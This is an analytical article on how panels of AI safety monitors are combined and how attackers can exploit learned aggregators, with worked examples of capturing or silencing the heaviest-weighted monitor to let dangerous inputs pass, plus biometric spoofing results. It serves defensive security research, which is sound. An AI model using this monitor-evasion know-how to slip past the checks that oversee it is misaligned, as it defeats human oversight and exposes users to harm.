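# Attacks on learned aggregators of safety monitors

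## Monitors, combining rules and what an attacker can reach

A safety monitor is a detector that runs alongside an AI system and scores its inputs, outputs, actions or internal state for signs of danger. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use monitors to catch requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks and, increasingly, to catch harmful actions by the models themselves. They usually run several monitors as a panel, and an aggregator (a rule or another model) uses the monitors' outputs to decide whether to let the exchange through, block it, or hand it to a person. Developers often fit the aggregator to data, so that monitors with a better record count for more. Besides the monitors, an attacker can then target the weights, the combining rule or the data used to fit them, any of which may be easier to attack than the whole panel.

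### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

The most familiar kind of monitor is a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into harmful and harmless. Its input may be the user's prompt, the AI system's reply, or both. *JurEE Not Judges* (Nasrabadi, 2024) describes a set of small classifiers for banking chatbots, each of which returns a probability for one kind of risk.

A probe works on activations instead of text. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes each word or word fragment (a token). The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of them and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

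score = σ(w·x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here x stands for the activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The AI system already computes the activations, so a probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token.

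A language-model judge is a general-purpose model given written instructions to assess an exchange. It answers in text and is among the more expensive monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with Google's Gemini models used as judges to detect cyberattack requests. The best probes had similar error rates at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

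Their judges returned a verdict. Most other monitors return a number, so someone has to choose a threshold τ above which it counts as an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of dangerous inputs that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that do. Lowering τ never reduces either rate. Even a small false positive rate is a problem when dangerous requests are rare. If 100 requests in a million are dangerous, a rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose their thresholds by minimizing a weighted error, in which a false alarm on everyday traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack 2.

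Research papers often omit the threshold and report AUROC, the probability that a random dangerous input scores higher than a random harmless one. AUROC can be very misleading. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes on an AI agent that met planted instructions in the results of its tools. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 cases with unsafe behavior at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10%, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. The sample of 38 unsafe cases was small, two short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, but part of the difficulty is statistical. A developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify a false positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, and even then has no guarantee of how many attacks the monitor will catch.

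### Seven ways to combine three monitors

Suppose a probe scores a dangerous prompt 0.40, a classifier scores it 0.70 and a judge scores it 0.90. Each has a threshold of 0.5, so only the classifier and the judge raise an alarm, and the three votes v are 0, 1 and 1.

The any-alarm rule, or OR, blocks a prompt if v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 1. Here the sum is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the rule blocks the prompt.

A majority vote among n members blocks if the number of alarms exceeds n/2. Two is more than 1.5, and the panel blocks again.

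In a weighted vote, each member has a weight w, and the panel blocks the prompt if w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ reaches a threshold θ. If the probe has weight 0.60, the classifier 0.25 and the judge 0.15, and θ = 0.5, the same votes add up to 0 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. The prompt now goes through because the probe, which raised no alarm, has most of the weight.

A score sum applies the weights to the scores and blocks if w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ ≥ θ. With the same weights, 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.55, which is enough to block, because the probe's score now contributes even though it fell just short of the probe's own threshold. Many systems add log-odds, or logits, instead of probabilities. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, so a single member with a probability very close to 0 or 1 can outweigh the others.

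Stacking trains a second model f on the members' outputs and blocks if f(s₁, s₂, s₃) ≥ θ. In the simplest case, f is a sum of the scores passed through σ, but it can also depend on combinations of scores. In f = σ(−5 + 6s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ + 2s₂s₃), the last term raises the output when the classifier and the judge both give high scores. For the example, this gives σ(0.96) = 0.72, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the prompt is blocked. Researchers also train such models on panels of only language-model judges.

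A gate makes the weights depend on the input x. The rule is then to block if g₁(x)s₁ + g₂(x)s₂ + g₃(x)s₃ ≥ θ, where the three g's add up to 1. If the gate treats the prompt as ordinary program code and assigns weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is 0.48 and the prompt passes. If it treats the same prompt as a chemistry question, with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the total is 0.81. Some gates put all the weight on one member.

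A cascade runs its members in order. In the two-threshold version that Kramár and colleagues use, a probe score s₁ ≤ τ₁ lets the input through, s₁ ≥ τ₂ blocks it, and a score in between sends it to the next member. With τ₁ = 0.2 and τ₂ = 0.9, the probe's score of 0.40 sends the prompt to the classifier, whose score of 0.70 exceeds its threshold, so the cascade blocks the prompt without running the judge. If τ₁ were 0.45, the prompt would pass at the first step, although both remaining members would have raised an alarm.

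### Why developers fit the rule to data

OR and majority voting need no training data. False alarms add up under OR, though it looks like the cautious choice. If each of n monitors has a false positive rate p and they err independently, the panel's rate is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Three monitors at 5% give 14.3%. Gao applies the same formula to one monitor that gets several chances to fire during a task. A 5% rate becomes 22.6% over five chances and 40.1% over ten. An agent that takes ten steps under three such monitors would set off a false alarm in 79% of harmless tasks. These figures assume independence; if the monitors all misfire on the same inputs, the panel's rate stays at 5%. A developer could also hold the three-monitor panel to 5% by lowering each monitor's false positive rate to about 1.7%, but each would then miss more attacks.

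A real stack refused more harmless prompts than the formula predicts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) assembled seven safeguards around an open language model, including a guard classifier, two probes and a filter for unlikely text. They set each adjustable safeguard to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. Combining the safeguards' separately measured rates gave a predicted refusal rate of 60% on harmless test prompts, but the stack refused 83%. It would probably refuse less everyday traffic, since many of the test prompts were harmless counterparts of harmful ones. Still, setting the safeguards to block 1% of one collection of harmless text did not keep the rate that low on another.

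Monitors also differ in what they are good at. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) lists scores for OpenAI's moderation service of 0.856 out of 1 on OpenAI's own test set and 0.588 on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot conversations. The ranking of two monitors can also reverse with the type of attack. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, while their chosen probe missed 26.3%. On prompts disguised with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safety training), Flash missed 8.7% and the probe 2.4%. A gate or a stacked model can learn such a pattern, but a majority vote cannot use it.

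A score of 0.7 from one classifier does not necessarily mean the same risk as 0.7 from another, and a judge may output only a word. One of Nasrabadi's main arguments for small classifiers is that they output probabilities, which let an operator set a separate threshold for each risk. When a panel mixes different kinds of monitor, fitting the aggregator to data makes their outputs comparable.

Cascades especially appeal to developers because they cost less to run. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of cases from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash and measured a lower error than the probe or Flash achieved alone. They also report that a cascade of the two can have a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its running cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

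### Panels in production

Anthropic has published the arithmetic of one such panel. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built to guard the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a cascade with a score sum inside it. A probe scores every exchange while the model is still writing its reply. If the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, a specially trained version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is

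z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

where both z's are logits. In a month-long trial on production traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The weights are nearly even. In earlier experiments Cunningham and colleagues had searched for the mix of a probe and a classifier that let the fewest attacks through, and equal weights came close to the best. Fitting weights to data does not have to produce a lopsided panel.

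Anthropic kept this design for later models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. A trained language-model classifier then decides whether to block, "in combination with the initial probe's verdict". On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused.

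OpenAI also layers its safeguards. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes production classifiers that back up the model's trained refusals, and a separate system that monitors for misaligned behavior whenever the model uses tools. In the internal version of that system, an alert pages staff who can stop the work.

### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker can only write an input. Every monitor receives the same text, file or image, and the attacker tries to craft one that enough of them will misclassify. This is a shared-input attack. The number of monitors that must fail depends on the aggregator. To get a dangerous prompt past the three monitors above, the attacker has to keep all three from flagging it under OR, and two under a majority vote. Under the weighted vote, keeping the probe from flagging it is enough.

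Some attackers control what one member outputs. They may have broken into the machine it runs on, tampered with the model before the developer installed it, or planted text that a judge follows as an instruction. The damage they can do again depends on the combining rule, and much less on how they gained control. In a score sum with scores between 0 and 1, a member with weight 0.15 can shift the total by at most 0.15. If the members report uncapped logits, the shift has no limit. Besides staying silent, a captured member can raise an alarm every time, which under OR can block all traffic.

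An attacker may also reach the data or feedback from which the aggregator learns its weights. Manipulating the weights this way changes how much each monitor counts but leaves the monitors themselves intact. Panels that keep learning after launch are the most exposed. One example is the panel proposed by Ghosh and colleagues, which uses human feedback to adjust the influence of its language-model moderators.

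Finally, an attacker can send many inputs, note which ones the system blocks, and estimate the weights from the pattern. Knowing the weights doesn't change any output by itself, but it makes the other attacks easier by showing which monitor is worth attacking. Alotaibi and Ahmed assume the attacker already knows the defense, because safeguards that hold up against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once someone optimized against them.

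Majority voting protects a panel of monitors better against independent mistakes than against an attacker. If three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous inputs, independently of one another, a majority vote misses only 2.8%, because at least two monitors must fail on the same input. If an attacker captures one monitor and keeps it silent, the panel blocks an input only when both of the others raise an alarm, so it misses 19%. The standard argument for voting assumes random errors, but an attacker places errors where they do the most harm. Distributed computing researchers plan for this by modeling a Byzantine member, which may output anything at any time.

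A monitor can fail in the same selective way without being captured. One of the probes in the stack of Alotaibi and Ahmed separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93 but blocked none of the prompts their attack produced, because the attack had moved its score into the harmless range. Nothing in its performance on ordinary inputs indicated this weakness. A captured monitor can be even more accurate on ordinary inputs, answering correctly on everything except the attacker's inputs, and an aggregator that learns its weights from past accuracy will give it more weight as a result.

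## How learned weights concentrate power in one monitor

An aggregator that learns from past accuracy must convert each monitor's accuracy into a weight. Around 1980, decision theorists found the best formula for this, assuming nobody is attacking the panel. The formula gives very accurate monitors very large weights, so a single monitor can end up deciding most or all cases.

### The best weights when nobody attacks

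Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied groups whose members share a goal but differ in their ability to choose correctly between two options. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, present the same result, which Shapley had proved in 1979. If the members err independently and both options are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a member with accuracy p is the logit of p, the logarithm of its odds of being right:

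w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a monitor is right on 80% of dangerous inputs and 80% of harmless ones. It is four times as likely to raise an alarm on a dangerous input as on a harmless one, so an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 4 and silence divides them by 4. If the monitors' errors are independent, their factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each alarm adds the monitor's weight and each silence subtracts it. The aggregator should block when the sum is above zero, which happens when the monitors raising an alarm hold more than half of the total weight.

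This rule picks the more likely answer for every possible pattern of votes, so no other rule makes fewer errors. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof and note that the rule is the same as naive Bayes. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses the same weights for questions with two possible answers.

A monitor that is right half the time gets a weight of 0. The weight rises to 0.85 at 70% accuracy, 2.20 at 90%, 4.60 at 99% and 6.91 at 99.9%, and because it is a logit, it has no upper limit. Once a monitor is accurate, each tenfold cut in its error rate adds about 2.3. A monitor with 99.9% accuracy outweighs eight monitors with 70% accuracy combined, which is appropriate as long as no attacker is causing the errors.

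Real monitors rarely have the same error rate on dangerous and harmless inputs. Engineers who combine radar and other sensors use a version of the formula that allows for this, the Chair-Varshney rule of 1986. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) describes it as a sum of the sensors' decisions, weighted by each sensor's rates of false alarms and missed signals. An alarm adds ln(true positive rate / false positive rate), and silence subtracts ln((1 − false positive rate) / (1 − true positive rate)). For a monitor that catches half of all dangerous inputs and has 1% false alarms, an alarm adds 3.91 and silence subtracts only 0.68. Developers who reduce false alarms to spare their users therefore give each remaining alarm more weight. An attacker who silences this monitor on an input it would have caught lowers the total by about 4.6.

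Both formulas assume that the monitors' errors are independent. When monitors tend to fail together, the aggregator counts the same evidence more than once. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends the Chair-Varshney rule to correlated errors.

### A panel of five

Consider five independent monitors, with danger and harmlessness equally likely beforehand.

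| Monitor | Accuracy | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2.94 | 41% |
| B | 80% | 1.39 | 19% |
| C | 75% | 1.10 | 15% |
| D | 70% | 0.85 | 12% |
| E | 70% | 0.85 | 12% |

The weights add up to 7.12, so a verdict needs more than 3.56. Monitor A and any one other monitor have a combined weight of at least 3.79, which is enough. Without A, any three monitors have at most 3.33, which is not enough, while all four have 4.18. So the verdict matches A's answer unless the other four monitors all disagree with it.

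When A is right, the panel errs only if B, C, D and E are all wrong, which has a probability of 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0045. When A is wrong, the panel is right only if the other four are all right, with a probability of 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.294. The accuracy of the weighted vote is therefore

0.95 × 0.9955 + 0.05 × 0.294 = 0.960

In a simple majority vote, A needs the support of two others when it is right, and three others must outvote it when it is wrong. The probabilities are 0.943 and 0.7175, which gives

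0.95 × 0.943 + 0.05 × 0.7175 = 0.932

A alone is right 95% of the time. The majority vote does worse than A, and the weighted vote does one point better than A. Shapley and Grofman give an example with the same pattern. In a group with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%, the best member alone is right 90.0% of the time, a majority vote 87.7% and a weighted vote 92.7%.

Now suppose an attacker captures one monitor and makes it always wrong, while the aggregator keeps its old weights.

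| Captured monitor | Accuracy of the weighted vote | Accuracy of a simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 93.2% |
| A | 29.4% | 71.8% |
| B | 92.9% | 78.3% |
| C | 93.3% | 80.4% |
| D or E | 93.6% | 82.4% |

If an attacker captures A, the weighted vote is right only when the other four monitors are all right. If any other monitor is captured, the weighted vote loses at most about three percentage points of accuracy, far less than the majority vote loses. If each of the five were equally likely to break down, the weighted vote would average 80.5% accuracy and the majority vote 79.0%. The weighted vote therefore does slightly better against a random fault but much worse against an attacker who can choose the target. If the attacker controls A on more than about 6% of inputs, the majority vote is more accurate overall. These figures are calculated for an invented panel, but researchers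 have also faked single sources in working fused systems and measured the drop in accuracy.

An attacker may need to be certain of success, for instance when all five monitors would correctly flag an input and the attacker has one chance to get it through. This requires capturing three monitors under a majority vote, but only two, A and any other, under the weighted vote.

The panel becomes more fragile as its best monitor improves. The odds factors of B, C, D and E multiply to 4 × 3 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 65.3, so once A's odds of being right exceed 65.3 to 1, an accuracy of about 98.5%, it outweighs the other four combined and decides alone. Improving A from 95% to 99% raises the panel's accuracy on ordinary inputs from 96.0% to 99.0%. But if an attacker then captures A, the panel's accuracy falls to zero, because the other four monitors cannot outvote it. Decision theorists call a rule that follows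 one member alone the "elitist expert rule", and *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* lists it among the rules that can be optimal.

### Weight and voting power

Monitor A has 41% of the weight but decides far more than 41% of the outcomes. Political scientists measure this influence with the Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf used in 1965 to argue that a county board's weighted voting was unfair. The index counts each member's swings, which are the combinations of other members' votes in which that member could change the result by changing its own vote. A member's power is its share of all members' swings.

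The four monitors other than A can vote in 16 ways. A's vote settles the outcome in 14 of them, all except the two in which the four agree. B's vote settles it only when C, D and E all vote against A, which happens in 2 of 16 combinations, and the same is true for each of C, D and E. That makes 14 + 4 × 2 = 22 swings, or cases where one monitor's vote settles the outcome, so A has 64% of the power and the others have 9% each. B is more accurate than E but has no more power. Weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, with a threshold of 4, would produce the same decisions.

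*Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* compares the Banzhaf index with the Shapley-Shubik index, another measure of power. If members join a coalition one by one, a member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of possible orders in which that member tips the result. On that measure, A has 60% of the power and the others have 10% each.

Both indices ignore how accurate the monitors are, as if every vote were a coin toss. An attacker cares more about how often a monitor's vote decides the outcome on a real input. A's vote is decisive about 70% of the time, whenever the other four monitors disagree among themselves. Each of the others is decisive between 3.5% and 4% of the time, so the gap on real inputs is even wider than the Banzhaf index suggests.

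A developer who reads a list of weights can miss all this, because very different weights can lead to identical decisions. Shapley and Grofman list several such sets of weights for their five-member group. The two best members each have 26% of the weight in one set and 47% in another. An attacker who observes only which inputs pass cannot tell which set is in use, but does not need to know.

A monitor doesn't have to be nearly perfect to decide alone. In a group of three with accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the best member has a weight of 0.85 and the other two have a combined weight of 0.61. Shapley and Grofman point out that raising the weakest member from 55% to 65% makes a simple majority optimal. The best member's weight is still 0.85, but its share of the power falls from 100% to a third. A developer can reduce a monitor's power without changing its weight by improving the weaker monitors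 around it.

### Weights from a short track record

In practice, a developer has to estimate the accuracies, usually by running each monitor on m labelled cases and counting its k correct answers. With the estimate k/m in the formula, a monitor that made no errors gets an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich point out that a perfect score may mean that the monitor is excellent or that the test was too small to reveal its errors.

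Their remedy is to start from an assumption about how accuracies are distributed. If every accuracy is equally likely beforehand, the best weight is

w = ln((k + 1) / (m − k + 1))

This is always finite but can still be large. If A were right on all of 65 test cases, its weight would be ln 66 = 4.19, just above the other four monitors' combined weight of 4.18, so A alone would determine the result. Yet a monitor that is right only 95.5% of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 65 right, and a developer who tries many monitors will probably see one do so.

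Berend and Kontorovich also simulated panels of five experts with small test sets. They compared log-odds weights, estimated from raw counts, with a cruder rule that weights each expert by estimated accuracy minus one half. The cruder rule did better until there were about 13 test cases per expert in one experiment and about 60 in another. Its weights can never exceed 0.5, so two experts with 75% accuracy are enough to balance a perfect one. Based on numerical searches, Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that when accuracies are known, using this rule instead of log-odds weights lowers the panel's accuracy by at most one sixteenth, or 6.25 percentage points. If they are right, unlimited weights have only a modest advantage over bounded ones, which matters for later proposals to cap a monitor's weight.

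Some aggregators must learn their weights without labelled cases. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* describes a method that estimates each detector's error rates by comparing its decisions with the combined decision of the other detectors. A detector therefore gains weight by agreeing with the others.

### The cheapest set to capture

To choose a target, an attacker has to compare a monitor's weight with the cost of capturing it. Call the cost c. It may stand for money, weeks of work, or the number of trial inputs needed to find one that the monitor misjudges. Suppose every monitor would flag the attacker's input. If W is the total weight and θ the threshold for blocking, the attacker looks for the set S of monitors that will

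minimize the sum of c over S, subject to: the sum of w over S > W − θ

Computer scientists call this a covering knapsack problem. The ordinary knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. Here the attacker looks for the set of monitors that takes the least effort to capture and has enough total weight. An attacker who wants to trigger a false alarm has a similar problem, in which the captured weight must reach θ.

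Defending against the two versions requires moving the threshold in opposite directions. If the developer lowers θ to 0.8 in the five-monitor panel, an alarm from any one monitor is enough to block a request. An attacker then has to keep all five monitors from raising an alarm to get something through, but can block harmless traffic by setting off whichever monitor is easiest to trigger. The monitors' accuracies alone don't determine the right threshold either. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the probability of danger is still only 11% when all five monitors raise an alarm, so the developer has to weigh false alarms against missed attacks, as Kramár and colleagues did.

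Election researchers call the attacker's problem bribery. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006) studies how hard it is to determine whether a briber with a fixed budget can make a chosen candidate win. When voters have both weights and prices, the problem is NP-complete even with two candidates, so nobody knows an efficient method for every case. In the proof, each voter's price equals their weight, and the briber's budget is half of the total. The bribery then succeeds only if some group of voters has exactly half of the total weight, and finding such a group is a well-known hard problem.

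The bribery problem is easy when all voters have the same price or the same weight. With two candidates, the briber starts with the heaviest voters if prices are equal, or the cheapest if weights are equal. Faliszewski and colleagues found that the problem is also easy when either the weights or the prices are small whole numbers. The hardness result doesn't protect safety monitors, because an attacker who knows the weights and the effort needed to subvert each monitor can check every possible set. Five monitors form only 32 sets, and ten form 1,024.

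In the five-monitor panel, only two kinds of set are worth comparing: A with one other monitor, and the four others without A. If all five take equal effort to attack, the set that takes the least effort includes A. If A takes 10 units of effort and each of the others takes 2, attacking A and one other takes 12 units while attacking B, C, D and E takes 8, so the attacker does better to leave A, the heaviest monitor, alone. When the other four take equal effort, this holds whenever A takes more than three times as much effort as each of them.

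A monitor's weight divided by the effort needed to capture it is a good first guide to the best target. In the example, this ratio is 0.29 for A and 0.42 for E. The ratio is only a guide because the captured monitors' combined weight has to pass a threshold. Once the attacker has A, any second monitor is enough, so the best choice is the one that takes the least effort to capture, whatever its weight.

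An attacker who can tolerate some failures could capture A alone, which lets about 71% of dangerous inputs through because the other four monitors then stop an input only when they all raise an alarm. Capturing B, C and D instead lets 33.5% through. By the figures above, capturing A costs 10 and capturing B, C and D costs 6, while an attack that always succeeds costs 8.

Research on sensor networks makes a similar comparison between a target's influence and the cost of attacking it. In a tree network, each sensor passes decisions up through other sensors to a central point. *Distributed Detection in Tree Topologies with Byzantines* (2013) points out that a sensor near the top can therefore alter the decisions of a large part of the network. *Distributed Detection in Tree Networks* (2014) proves that if every sensor has M others directly below it, an attacker with a limited budget does better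 to attack the higher sensors, as long as the most expensive sensor costs no more than M times as much as the cheapest. Beyond that ratio the proof no longer applies, and the extra influence may not justify the higher cost.

The risk of concentrating weight in one monitor also depends on how the defender uses its resources. Levitin, Hausken and Ben Haim (2013) analysed a game in which a defender protects a set of voting units and chooses which of them will vote, and an attacker then picks units to attack. If the defender protects every unit, the best number of voters is either one or the largest possible odd number. If the defender protects only the voters, the best number grows with the defender's advantage in resources. A single well-protected voter is sometimes the best design, which suggests that a developer with a dominant monitor could reasonably either spread the weight or spend heavily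 on making that monitor harder to fool.

### Is the heaviest monitor the hardest to fool?

A developer could reply that the heaviest monitor earned its weight by being the most accurate. If it is also the hardest to fool, the weights favor the monitor that is safest to rely on, and an attacker would rather face the weaker ones. This argument has some merit, because a monitor that makes fewer errors leaves fewer for an attacker to find by chance. Adding the four weaker monitors to A also helps if an attacker captures A, since the panel is still right 29.4% of the time, while A alone would always be wrong.

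But the argument holds only if accurate monitors also resist attacks, and the probe that blocked none of the attack prompts in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests was accurate. Accuracy is an average over a test set, so a monitor can score 99% and still fail on every input written in some unusual style, if that style makes up less than 1% of the test set.

Tests of the classifiers that developers place around language models provide more evidence. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones, most of them harmful requests in a professional or otherwise plausible setting. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the published prompts, at 91.0%, but reached only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B went from 56.2%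 to 49.7%. If an aggregator had computed log-odds weights from the published prompts, it would have given Qwen3Guard a weight of 2.31 and Granite Guardian 0.25, so Qwen3Guard would have counted about nine times as much despite doing much worse on the new prompts.

The study is stronger evidence that rankings can reverse than of which model to trust. The new set was small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and Young wrote its prompts to get past such models. The most accurate model on the new prompts, Meta's LlamaGuard-3-1B, scored only 51.0% and wrongly blocked more than a third of harmless prompts across the whole test. A monitor that blocks more of everything will look resistant on a set that is nearly all harmful. Young also did not tailor prompts to each model, which a determined attacker would do, so even the lower scores may be too high. Attackers can also cause false alarms.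 In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), small changes to harmless images made a guardrail model classify many of them as unsafe.

A developer could instead use the same formula to compute the weights from accuracy under attack, but the weights would then depend on which attacks were tested and how much effort went into each. A monitor might withstand a day of attempts, and be weighted on that result, but fail after a week.

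## What happened when one source in a fused system was faked

The figures for the five-monitor panel assume that an attacker can take over one monitor without affecting the others. Researchers who study biometrics and self-driving cars have tested this situation directly, because their systems combine separate physical sensors. A fake finger on a fingerprint reader, for example, doesn't change what the camera records.

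### How biometric systems combine scores

A biometric matcher compares a new sample, such as a photo of a face, with the stored sample of the person the user claims to be, and returns a match score. A system with several matchers fuses their scores and accepts the user if the fused score reaches a threshold. Its false acceptance rate is the share of impostors it accepts, which corresponds to the share of dangerous inputs that a panel of monitors misses. Its false rejection rate is the share of genuine users it rejects.

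The simplest fusion rule is a score sum with equal weights. A developer can also fit the weights, choosing those that best separate the fused scores of genuine users from those of impostors. The likelihood-ratio rule uses more information. For each matcher, it estimates how common a score s is among genuine users (G) and among impostors (I), and multiplies the ratios:

f = [p(s₁|G) / p(s₁|I)] × [p(s₂|G) / p(s₂|I)]

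If the estimates are correct and the matchers' errors are independent, this rule rejects the fewest genuine users possible at a given false acceptance rate. It extends the log-odds vote from yes-or-no answers to exact scores. As in that vote, a matcher that separates genuine users from impostors well can outweigh the other.

Designers commonly believed that an intruder would have to fake every trait to get past a fused biometric system. Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009) challenged this belief in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*. Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010) pointed out in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system* that each added sensor also gives an intruder another place to attack.

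Ling, Rodrigues and Lee (2009), in *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica*, measured the effect of faking one source in a system that combined a face matcher and a fingerprint matcher. They created artificial users by pairing faces and fingerprints from two public collections, fitted the fusion rules on 40 of these users and tested them on another 60. To simulate a perfect fake, they combined a real image of the target's face with an impostor's own fingerprint. At a threshold that let in 0.1% of ordinary impostors, the likelihood-ratio rule, one of the two best rules when nothing was faked, accepted 42.99% of these attempts.

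Their remedy was to include fakes in the model of impostor behavior. They assumed that 1% of impostors try to fake a trait and that a successful fake scores exactly like the real person. They used their own judgment to set the chance that an attempt fails at 0.3 for faces and 0.7 for fingerprints. The extended rule limits the influence of an excellent score because it may come from a fake. With these values, the formula implies that the fused ratio can't exceed about 252 times the fingerprint's ratio, however good the face score is, or about 769 times the face's ratio, however good the fingerprint score is. The extended rule accepted only 4.33% of the simulated fakes.

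### Tests with real fakes

Biggio, Akhtar and colleagues found in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* that faking one trait can be enough to fool a fused system. They also found that assuming perfect fakes can be too pessimistic, since a rubber finger, for example, may score lower than a real one.

*Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks* (Akhtar, 2012), a doctoral thesis from the same laboratory, reports detailed error rates. The fake fingerprints were casts in silicone, latex, gelatin or alginate, made with the cooperation of the fingers' owners. The fake faces were printed photos, photos shown on a laptop screen, and personal photos that volunteers supplied. Akhtar again paired faces and fingerprints from different people, and averaged the results over 25 random splits of the data. The table gives the results for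 latex fingerprints and photos on a screen, at a threshold that lets in 1% of ordinary impostors.

| Fusion rule | Genuine users rejected | Accepted: fake face | Accepted: fake fingerprint | Accepted: both fake | Accepted: simulated perfect fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score sum, equal weights | 17.4% | 15.6% | 28.4% | 46.0% | 69.0% |
| Score sum, fitted weights | 5.1% | 2.2% | 64.9% | 67.8% | 95.1% |
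| Likelihood ratio | 5.5% | 1.2% | 64.9% | 66.4% | 95.2% |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 5.6% | 1.2% | 64.7% | 66.0% | 94.9% |

With fitted weights, the result depends almost entirely on the fingerprint. A latex finger raises acceptance from 1% to 64.9%, and adding a fake face raises it by only three more percentage points. Equal weights cut the success of the best single fake by more than half, but the system then rejects more than three times as many genuine users. A developer who spreads the weight to limit the damage from one faked source may therefore cause many more errors when there is no attack.

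The extended rule, which worked well against simulated faces, made almost no difference here. One likely reason is the low threshold. A likelihood ratio reaches t for at most one ordinary impostor in t, so a threshold that lets in 1% of them can't be higher than 100. A fingerprint that may still contribute a factor of 769 can often exceed that. Akhtar also left out the measure of sample quality that the original rule used.

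Assuming that fakes were perfect overstated the danger from fake fingerprints. With fitted weights, the predicted success rate was 95.1%, but the measured rate for latex fakes was 64.9%. In a separate test with silicone fingers, the predicted rate was 96.4% and the measured rate was 19.4%. For faces, the accuracy of the assumption depended on the photo. A photo on a screen that resembled the stored image did nearly as well as a perfect fake, while personal photos gave an impostor no advantage.

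Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, turned this correction into a model. They describe a fake's score as a mixture:

fake score = α × genuine score + (1 − α) × impostor score

An α of 0 means the fake is no better than the impostor's own trait, and an α of 1 means it is perfect. The average α was 0.08 for the weakest group of fake fingerprints, 0.40 for the group that includes latex, and 0.91 for photos on a screen. According to the paper, a fusion rule designed against perfect fakes can give a worse balance between everyday errors and security.

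Weak fakes can still do a lot of damage. The silicone fingers in Akhtar's test belong to the weakest group, moving the score only about 8% of the way from an impostor's to the real person's, but they raised acceptance from 1% to 19.4%. Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues found the same pattern in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, where they simulated fakes of varying strength using the scores of 517 people. In one system, acceptance rose from 1% to more than 50% once a fake fingerprint moved the score 15% of the way. Weak fake faces did less damage, but strong ones always pushed acceptance above 10%.

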